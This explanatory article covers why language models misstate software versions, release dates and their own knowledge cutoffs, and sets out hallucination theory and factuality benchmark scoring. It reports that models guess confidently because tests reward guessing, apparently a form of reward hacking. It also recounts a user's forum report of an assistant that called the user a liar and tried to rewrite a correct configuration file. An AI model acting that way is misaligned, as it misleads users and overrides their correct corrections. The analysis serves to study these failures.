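# How Reliable Language Models Are About Software Versions and Release Dates, and Why They Misreport What They Know

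## Version numbers, release dates and what a language model remembers

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large collections of text and answer questions by continuing the text they are given. Programmers often ask them which release of a language is newest, when a release came out, or which release of a library to install. Wrong answers are hard to notice because an invented version number looks like a real one. Models also misstate their own version and the date their knowledge ends.

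In a small test on 2 May 2024, the developer jsr6720 (2024), in *Finding llm training data limits*, asked two assistants, running models that are now old, for the latest 2.x version of the programming language Ruby. Meta's Llama gave 2.7.7, with a release date of 21 March 2023. ChatGPT-4 gave 2.7.6, with a release date of 12 April 2022. The correct answer was 2.7.8, which the Ruby maintainers released on 30 March 2023.

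Both models named real releases that a newer one had replaced. ChatGPT-4 gave the right date for the version it named, but Llama did not. *Ruby 2.7.7 Released*, by the Ruby maintainer who signs as usa (2022), announced that version on 24 November 2022, four months before the date Llama gave. Llama's reply also included a link to a Bing search result, so it may not have relied only on its training. The correct answer, 2.7.8, had not changed for thirteen months by May 2024. Nakamaura's *Ruby 3.2.2, 3.1.4, 3.0.6 and 2.7.8 Released* described it as the expected last release of the 2.7 series. The error matters in practice because 2.7.8 fixed two security holes.

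### Version numbers and registries

A version number identifies one release of a program or library. The best-known scheme, *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer), uses three whole numbers in the order major, minor, patch. Maintainers raise the major number when they make a change that breaks code written for earlier releases, the minor number when they add something without breaking anything, and the patch number when they only fix bugs. Raising one number resets those to its right to zero. The parts are separate counters, not decimals, so 1.10.0 follows 1.9.0, and Python 3.10 is newer than Python 3.9. A label after a hyphen, as in 1.0.0-alpha, marks a preview that comes before 1.0.0. Maintainers may not change the contents of a published release, so any correction needs a new number.

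A scheme this regular makes version numbers easy to guess. After 1.9.0, the natural candidates are 1.9.1, 1.10.0 and 2.0.0, so someone who had never seen the project's release list would have a fair chance of naming a real release.

Many libraries break the pattern. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Versioning*, most Python projects use a scheme that resembles semantic versioning, but most of them, especially the larger ones, do not follow it strictly. NumPy, the standard library for numerical work, calls its version of the scheme "loose", and its minor releases can break existing code. The installer pip numbers its releases by the calendar, so 23.12 would mean December 2023. Other projects number their releases serially (41, 42, 43). Post-releases such as 1.2.0.post1 make small corrections that leave the software itself unchanged, and "epochs" such as 1!1.0 keep versions in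 the right order when a project changes schemes. A guess that assumes the three-number pattern will be wrong in many of these cases.

A package registry is the official public store of a language's libraries and their releases, so it shows which versions exist. According to the documentation for the *JSON API* of PyPI, Python's registry, PyPI lists each project's releases by version number, along with the upload time of each file, the Python versions the file needs, any known security vulnerabilities and the project's latest version. It also flags "yanked" releases, which the maintainers have withdrawn from ordinary use. A short program can therefore check whether a version exists, how old it is and whether a newer one has replaced it. Python's *PEP 700*, a specification for package indexes, defines the upload time as the moment a file reached the index, in UTC, but a maintainer's announcement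 can easily have a slightly different date. A strict test of release dates has to specify in advance which of the two counts.

A release date doesn't change after the release, but the latest version does. Python 3.14 was the newest stable series until 3.15.0 replaced it on 9 October 2026, as van Kemenade (2026) announced in *Python 3.15.0 (final) is here!*. Four days later, Python's website (Python, 2026) offered 3.16.0a1, a first early preview, so which Python is the latest now also depends on whether previews count. Some projects release new versions even more often. In *Ruby 3.4.8 Released*, k0kubun (2025) described a plan to release a new version in the then-current Ruby series every two months, but warned that the schedule might shift.

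Planned release dates slip too. In September 2026, Python Insider's *Python 3.15.0 candidate 2 is here!* (2026) listed the final release for 1 October. The developers then found late problems, and van Kemenade (2026), in *Python 3.15.0 candidate 3 is here!*, postponed the release by about a week. Training text that stopped in September would include only the original plan, so a model trained on it could mistake 1 October for the actual release date.

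### What a model answers from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a few digits or a dot. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A version number usually takes several steps, so the model builds "2.7.7" piece by piece rather than looking it up in a list.

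The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token in a huge body of general text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations, instructions and people's preferences between answers. The weights then mostly stay fixed until the next release. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) gives two reasons why developers seldom update a finished model. Updating a large model is often impractical, and new training can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

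Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from its weights alone, without search or documents. It is weak on versions because the training text includes old announcements of a "latest version" alongside new ones. Each was true when it was written, and the old ones remain. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, which covers OpenAI models from GPT-2 to the GPT-4o series, uses the height of a mountain to point out that a model does not always give the most recent figure in its training text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, contrast reliance on this knowledge with the practice of a careful developer, who reads change logs and security notices before choosing a version. A model working from its weights cannot check whether the release it names is current, safe or even installable.

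The system prompt and web search can both make up for this. The system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, often with today's date, the model's name and its cutoff. Search brings in current pages, and OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* recommends it for recent information. In Austin (2024), a question that seemed to lie past GPT-4o's cutoff triggered a web search, and the model answered correctly. A correct answer from an assistant with search is therefore weak evidence of what its weights hold, and experimenters have to switch search off to measure parametric knowledge.

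A model may also fail to use a source that it has access to. CHAINS, a research project at the Swedish university KTH, observes that coding agents (models that edit files and run commands by themselves) frequently write a project's list of dependencies from memory. These lists often pin libraries, which means naming the exact version of each one to install. A pin written from memory can already be many releases out of date when the agent writes it.

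### Three dates called the cutoff

A model's "knowledge cutoff" can mean at least three different dates, which can be years apart, though people speak of it as a single date.

The declared cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The effective cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge of a given source or subject is current when tested. It can vary by subject, because the training text may cover one topic up to the last month but contain little about another after some earlier year. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when a user asks when its knowledge ends.

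The declared, measured and self-reported knowledge cutoffs of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B span almost three years. Pęzik and colleagues list its declared cutoff as July 2024, place the drop in its knowledge of news events at September 2023, and record September 2021 as the model's own answer. A model's answer can also change between tests. Austin got October 2023 when he first tested GPT-4o and June 2023 when he repeated the test.

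Researchers sometimes have to rely on the weakest of these dates, the cutoff a model reports for itself. Of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested, six come from developers who publish no cutoff, so the team asked the models themselves. Any finding that such a model named a version released after its cutoff therefore depends partly on the cutoff the model reported.

### Four kinds of question

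Questions about versions look alike on the page, but they differ in what would make an answer right.

1. *When did this version come out?* This is a fixed fact. For Ruby 2.7.7 the answer is 24 November 2022 and will remain so. If the release is well covered in the training text, the age of that text is no excuse for a wrong answer.
2. *What is the newest version?* This is a moving fact. From its weights alone a model can at best give the answer that held when its data ended, and add that date. Whoever marks the answer needs to know the day of the question as well as the registry's contents.
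3. *Which version should this code use?* This is a choice. It depends on the rest of the project, and several answers may be acceptable.
4. *Which version are you, and where does your knowledge end?* This is a question about the model itself. No package registry holds the answer. Most of the pretraining text is older than the finished model, so a correct reply has to come largely from post-training or from the system prompt.

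Which version to use is the question people most often confuse with whether a version exists or which one is newest. An existing version can be a bad choice. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model pins version 41.0.3 of the Python library cryptography, which exists and installs without errors but has seven publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The newest version can also be a bad choice, since many projects run on old releases of a language and would break on a new one.

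Installers also affect which version is used. Microsoft (2026) describes agents that set up a new JavaScript project with the command npx and name no version, assuming they will get the latest. However, the package manager behind npx prefers a release that declares itself compatible with the installed version of Node, the JavaScript runtime, and it treats very old releases that declare nothing as compatible with every version. The agent can therefore end up with a project layout from 2020 without having named a wrong version.

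### Five kinds of error

A fabricated version number appears to follow a library's numbering pattern but was never released. The recurring example in Wang and colleagues' data is opencv-python 4.8.0. OpenCV, a computer-vision library, uses four-part numbers on PyPI, such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. Several models drop the last part and give 4.8.0, which installers cannot find.

A stale version is a real release that the model presents as current or recommends although newer ones exist. Models from different companies keep proposing version 2.31.0 of requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, long after newer versions appeared. *An AI skill for skeptical dependency management* (2026) reports that Claude did the same with Ruby libraries, pinning them to versions that had been current two years earlier. Stale versions are harder to catch than fabricated ones because they usually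 install.

An extrapolated version is a guess that continues the pattern of past releases. If that version doesn't exist, it is also a fabricated version. If it does, it will pass a registry check, and only comparing its release date with the model's training cutoff can reveal that it was a guess. For example, Wang and colleagues found NumPy 2.2.5, released in April 2025, in the output of six models with cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025. They concluded that the models could not have learned the number and must have inferred it.

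That conclusion is safer for some of the six than for others. Four of the cutoffs are self-reported. One of them, April 2024 for Kimi K2.5, is hard to reconcile with tests by Pęzik and colleagues, in which the earlier Kimi K2 showed some knowledge of the news up to January 2025. Llama 4 Scout is a much clearer case because its listed cutoff is August 2024 and Meta released it on 5 April 2025.

A model can also give the wrong release date for a real version, as Llama did when it dated Ruby 2.7.7 to 21 March 2023. This error doesn't harm an installation, but it misleads anyone checking whether a release came before or after a security fix.

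The last error is denying that a real release exists. In *FALSE BUG*, a 2025 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user described changing a program to call Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then a new model. The editor's automatic reviewer, BugBot, flagged the change as a bug on the grounds that "Claude 4" did not exist. The user suspected that BugBot ran on an older model and that its prompt left out the date.

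A model can also keep denying that a version exists after a user corrects it. The user who opened *Outdated Programming Knowledge for all Models*, another thread on that forum, complained that Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek all gave Python 3.12 as the latest version. The user said that the assistant, after being shown a screenshot, a link and the text of the 3.13 release, called them a liar and tried to rewrite the project's configuration file. This is one angry user's report, with no logs attached. Still, it describes a worse outcome than an ordinary stale answer, because the model's outdated version would have replaced a correct one that a person had already supplied.

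## Why training on text leads models to guess dates and version numbers

A model can give a wrong release date even if every date in its training text is correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explained why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with a proof that covers many kinds of fact. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. The paper is about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. They argue that pretraining makes models guess, and that developers then reward guessing through the way they score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in Nature, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

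In their opening example, from May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

### Judging statements and generating them

The proof begins with telling true statements from false ones, a task that looks easier than answering questions. In this imagined test, half of the statements are true and come from the training text. The other half are chosen at random from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can be used for this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "true" if its probability is above a threshold of one divided by the number of plausible false statements, and as "false" otherwise.

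Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which does badly on this test must also generate falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. The misjudgement rate is the share of the model's verdicts in the test that are wrong. The fraction in brackets compares the number of true statements with the number of plausible false ones, and is usually small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the text it learns from.

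Suppose a small library's release year is known, but the training text never mentions the exact date. One day is right and 364 are wrong. With no other information, the model gives each day a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as false, which is wrong for the half of the test items that are true. The misjudgement rate is therefore one half and δ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which matches the error rate of picking one of the 365 days at random.

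The factor of two arises because false statements make up only half of the test. If the model gives a false statement a probability above the threshold, that statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgement rate. Below the threshold, the misjudged statements are the true ones. A calibrated model gives all the statements below the threshold, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training text. Few of them are true, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

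The result therefore matters only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty. OpenAI's measurements, which the 2025 paper reprints, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

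A model could avoid every error by replying "I don't know" to everything, but it would be useless at predicting text, which is the aim of pretraining. The proof covers only models that have had no training beyond pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is not inevitable after that stage.

### Facts that appear only once

For some facts, it is possible to estimate from the training text how often a model will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary if no pattern predicts it. In their definition, each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way and is chosen at random, independently of all the others. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

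A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to predict the share of future examples that will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the text never gave. The model can only guess those or abstain, so a model fresh from pretraining should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

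A model can get every singleton right and still have an error rate close to the singleton rate. The paper describes such a learner to show that its bound is close to the best possible. The learner memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and spreads its guesses evenly over the rest, so all of its errors fall on facts it never saw.

The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections:

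error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays W is 364, so 2/W is about half a percentage point. The correction for N can be much larger. With 100 million examples it is 1.5 points, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With a million examples the floor drops below 8%, and with 10,000 there is no floor.

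In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. They then deliberately worsened the model's calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, and in some cases this halved the hallucination rate. Both results fit the theorem, including its implication that a worse-calibrated model can make fewer errors. The simulations controlled how often each fact appeared, whereas in web text one fact may appear in dozens of wordings.

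More training text does not necessarily end hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) starts from an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala that weakens as the training text grows, which left open whether enough data would solve the problem. The paper proves that, with high probability, a model that generates statements beyond those it has seen will still produce falsehoods at a comparable rate. Within that framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond its training text.

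### How well dates and versions fit the theory

Release dates are close to arbitrary facts, since a schedule can narrow the range but seldom fixes the day. The date of a major Python release appears in announcements, news stories and tutorials, while a bug-fix release of a small library may get one line in one change log. The theory therefore predicts more wrong dates for obscure releases. It can't be used to estimate how many, because Kalai and colleagues did not count how often release dates appear in training text. Their bound also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in that text, so a programmer who mostly asks about little-known libraries should expect more wrong answers.

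Repetition in the training data doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Authors list their books and articles on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so few references should appear only once in the data, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such details less reliably than a database. Release dates seem similar, since the same date can appear in a change log, a registry page and an announcement. Even if few release dates appeared only once, that would be weak evidence that models report them correctly.

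Version numbers fit the theory less well because their patterns leave only a few natural candidates for the next release. If a question has ten plausible wrong answers, the term 2/W is 20 percentage points, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. The proof in *Innovation* is also weaker here because it relies on few unseen statements being true, and the next number in a series is often real. A model can therefore correctly name a release it never saw, as several probably did with NumPy 2.2.5.

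The same regularity explains why wrong version numbers look so convincing. A model that drops the last part of opencv-python 4.8.0.74 is following the usual three-part pattern. Kalai and colleagues put errors of this sort in a separate category, which they attribute to a poor model rather than a missing fact. Their example is a letter-counting test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three. One likely reason is that it processes words as tokens rather than letters. A related model that spelled the word out step by step got it right. Either a poor model or a missing fact could produce a fabricated version number, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

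### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the information to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have an incentive to limit this training, because they compare models on tests that reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that the tests create this incentive but do not directly cause hallucinations.

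Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming a library's newest version correctly. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Under this rule, even a random guess at a day of the year scores slightly more on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing the version scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better.

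Most of the influential tests mark answers as either right or wrong. The paper examined ten, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which models repair real software and are marked only on whether the repair passes its tests. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how much the grading method matters. The last column below shows right answers minus wrong answers.

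| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini in the ordinary test, even though it got three-quarters of the questions wrong. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the ordinary test because it abstained from some questions, not because it was less able to answer them.

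They propose stating the marking scheme in the question. The instructions give a confidence target, t, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, a guess scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which doesn't match its formula; the 2026 version has 3.) The 30% guess falls below all three targets. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cite this argument in support of their benchmark's one-point penalty.

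In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. When the penalty for wrong answers was stated, versions of the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty. Stating the penalty without the safeguard was not enough, because at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

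These results show that marking can change which model or method looks best. They don't show that a model trained under different marking would guess less, because the researchers trained no models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, makes a related criticism of Kalai and colleagues, who name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them by experiment. The study compares questions about obscure real things with questions that have no answer. A model has about equally little information in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The same method would work for software versions, by comparing questions about a little-known real release with questions about an invented one.

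### Stale answers and the weight of old text

The singleton argument does little to explain why models give stale version numbers. It assumes that the training text contains no false statements, and it applies to errors about facts missing from that text. Stale answers come from statements in the text that were once true and often repeated.

Two of the paper's side remarks come closer, though it treats neither formally. The first is "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that models copy errors from their training text, although an old announcement only became wrong with time. The second is "latent context", where the right answer depends on something the question leaves out, as when someone asks about phones but means landlines. In a question about the latest version, the missing context is often the date.

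An example with invented numbers shows how accurate text can favour an old answer. Suppose a library released version A 24 months before the training data end, version B 12 months before and version C 1 month before. Each version gets 100 mentions a month while it is the newest and 20 a month afterwards.

| Version | Mentions while newest | Mentions afterwards | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
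| A | 12 × 100 = 1,200 | 12 × 20 = 240 | 1,440 | 54% |
| B | 11 × 100 = 1,100 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 1,120 | 42% |
| C | 1 × 100 = 100 | 0 | 100 | 4% |

A language model that gave the most frequent answer would output A, which is two releases behind. A model that picked versions in proportion to their mentions would output C only 4% of the time.

Removing the later mentions of old versions barely helps. If the text contained only mentions from the months when each version was the newest, C's share would still be about 4%. If releases come at regular intervals, the newest version doesn't catch up with its predecessor over time either, because the next release replaces it by the time it has been the newest for as long as its predecessor was.

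Errors caused by old text should also be more consistent than guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, whereas old text makes a model favour the same version every time. Models from different companies should also favour the same version, since they learn from much of the same web. Requests 2.31.0 recurs across companies, which fits this.

The remedies for guessing would therefore work less well on stale versions. Asking twice and comparing the answers would catch many invented dates, but a model that named version A both times would pass. A confidence target could also fail. If a model's confidence matched the shares in the table, it would give A 54%, which is above a 50% target, so it would answer A and lose a point.

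The frequency model counts mentions without their dates, but many pages state their date, and release announcements often name the version they replace. Version numbers also rise over time, so a language model could default to the highest one it has seen. Post-training may reinforce that tendency, and a system prompt with today's date can indicate that newer releases probably exist. All of this makes C a more likely answer. Other factors make C less likely. People go on writing about a release long after it appears, so data collected a month later miss most of what the web will eventually contain about C. Programmers also copy old lists of dependencies from project to project. Developers may filter or weight text by age, and the order of training may matter too. The 4% is therefore not a forecast for real models. Researchers can measure a real model's lag by checking the versions it chooses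 against a package registry.

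## Question-and-answer tests of dates and numbers

Researchers test what a model remembers by switching off search, asking it short questions and comparing its replies with an answer key. Four well-known tests work this way: SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified, the parametric part of the FACTS Leaderboard, and AA-Omniscience. All four include questions whose answers are dates or numbers, but their papers don't report separate scores for those questions, so the tests are only indirect evidence about software releases. An experiment on historical events shows more clearly how precisely models remember dates.

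### How researchers choose the questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A second trainer answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers and numbers 15.3%. One question asks for the day, month and year when Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold.

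Trainers had to ask "what year" or "what date" rather than "when", so that the question fixed how precise the answer should be. Each answer had to stay the same over time, and people had to be able to find it by the end of 2023. Even so, the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, partly because good sources disagree. Two reputable websites, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, and sources can also disagree about release dates.

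A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found more serious faults in SimpleQA. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, about one in twelve of its date questions, so a model's score on dates depended partly on its recall of Colombian local history. Their revised version, *SimpleQA Verified*, removes near-duplicates like these and has fewer questions with the most common types of answer, including dates. It also corrects answer keys that were more or less precise than the question required. Roughly a fifth of its 1,000 answers are numbers. Models with search get nearly all the questions right, so the test is only useful for measuring memory.

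*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), also from Google, includes 2,104 questions on parametric knowledge. The researchers started from questions that many users had shown an interest in, then picked the less common topics. The answers include dates, numbers, people and places. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training text, so a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model failed to recall a fact than that the fact was missing from its training text.

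All these researchers favoured hard questions. OpenAI's trainers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong, and Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five models with downloadable weights all got wrong. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor measure of how often a model gets an ordinary release date wrong. In the FACTS results of December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 76.4%, on questions that five other models had all got wrong.

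### How close an answer has to be

In SimpleQA, a ChatGPT model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A number has to be right to the last significant figure of the answer key. If the key is "120k", 115k and 124k are correct, but 113k is not.

That rule makes sense for quantities but not for version numbers. As a decimal, 3.12 rounds to 3.1, so a grader that followed the rule literally would accept Python 3.12 where the answer was Python 3.1, which is eleven minor versions earlier.

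Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with a range for each question. Of the 201 numerical answers they sorted, 89, mostly small counts, had to match exactly. Another 84 were allowed a margin of about 1%, and 12 very large figures about 5%. The remaining 16 were identifiers, codes or errors, to which a margin doesn't apply. A version number is also an identifier, because it makes no sense to say that an answer is within 1% of the right release. Cheng and colleagues also use ranges, and accept anything from 203 to 206 °C for the boiling point of triphosgene.

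AA-Omniscience explicitly requires versions to match exactly. The grader's instructions include a question about which NumPy release first supported a particular input, with the answer in the format x.y.z. The correct answer is 1.5.0, and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect. This is harsh, since most readers would understand "1.5", but a missing part can matter, as it does with opencv-python 4.8.0.

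The grading instructions for SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience allow no margin of error for dates, so a release date that is off by one day counts the same as one that is off by ten years.

The tests also treat hedged answers differently. If a model replies that the newest version is either 3.12 or 3.13, SimpleQA counts the answer as wrong because one of the two contradicts the answer key. SimpleQA Verified counts it as not attempted unless the model settles on one of them.

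SimpleQA's single-number summary, the F-score, combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share it got right among those it attempted. With c right answers, i wrong answers and n abstentions:

F-score = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues point out that a model always gains from guessing if it is at least 50% sure, and the F-score formula also rewards much less certain guesses. Answering instead of abstaining adds one to the denominator, while a right answer adds two to the numerator. On average, guessing therefore raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than about half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% would gain by guessing a version number that it had only a 25% chance of getting right.

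The overall results don't reveal a score for dates either. GPT-4o got 38.2% of SimpleQA right in the original tests. Because dates are 32.8% of the answers, it could have reached that total with every date right or every date wrong. Haas and colleagues warn that too many questions of one type can penalise a model with a particular weakness, "such as in date processing", but they don't measure that weakness, which wouldn't be hard to do because both datasets record the type of each answer.

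### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The company splits the software engineering results by programming language, and Jackson and colleagues list Python data libraries as one of 89 sub-topics.

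Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, and to filter out any that were too easy or ambiguous. They list dates, names, numbers and locations as typical answers but don't say how common each is. They acknowledge that relying on one model to write the questions could favour related models.

The model being tested gets no search or other tools. It is instructed to reply with just the answer and to make clear when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is partially correct if it is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the expected answer is 24.8.

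If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three measures are:

- Accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- Net Score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The Net Score, which the company originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

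The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 70% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 70% of those questions and abstained or gave a partial answer to the rest, not that 70% of all its answers were wrong.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. The table shows four of the models, with the scores for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku calculated from the other two columns.

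| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 guessed more often when it didn't have the right answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model but still scored below zero. Although it rarely guessed, it knew so little that it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in software engineering, but that ranking covers topics from command-line options to library functions, so it doesn't show which model was best on versions.

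Scores have risen quickly since then. In early March 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with a score of 33. In October the company replaced the test with version 1.1 and dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each question once. The company has also changed the grading model twice since launch, so small differences between old and new results don't mean much.

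On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a Net Score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The top score had risen from 4.8 to 54 in a year, even though the questions had become harder. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later in November, so this ranking doesn't include them.

### Choosing between two models

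Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that leaderboard, 68%, but ranked third on Net Score.

The Net Score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a Net Score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 22 ÷ 32, or 69%.

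Gemini 4 Carbon had a Net Score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is A, its share of wrong answers is 0.11 × (1 − A). The Net Score then gives:

A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54

A is therefore 0.65 ÷ 1.11, or about 59%, and the share of wrong answers is about 5%. Partial answers don't affect these results, only how many of the remaining questions the model left completely unanswered.

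| Out of 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partial or no answer | 10 | 37 |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't check the answers. It leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer, but only about one in fourteen of its definite answers is wrong, compared with almost one in four for Fable 5.1.

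Someone who can check each answer in a few seconds, for instance by looking up a version in a package registry, might prefer Fable 5.1. It gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions but also about 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. These figures cover all six domains, and either model could do better or worse on software versions.

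### Years, months and days

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could date events from short descriptions. The researchers collected events from Wikipedia's pages about individual years, from 1750 to 2023, and removed any whose description contained a year. They asked the models for the full date, the month and year, or just the year, using 3,000 events for each level of precision. The models wrote dates in many formats, so the researchers built a program to read the answers and check for exact matches.

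The models are now old, but the differences between the columns are still informative.

| Model | Full date right | Month and year right | Year right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 13.0% | 17.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 24.6% | 22.2% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 32.9% | 49.9% | 70.5% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 36.0% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Command R+ | 38.7% | 47.2% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 77.0% |

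Every model was much more accurate on years than on full dates, but the gap varied a lot. GPT-4's accuracy was about a quarter lower for full dates than for years, while Llama 3.1's was three-quarters lower.

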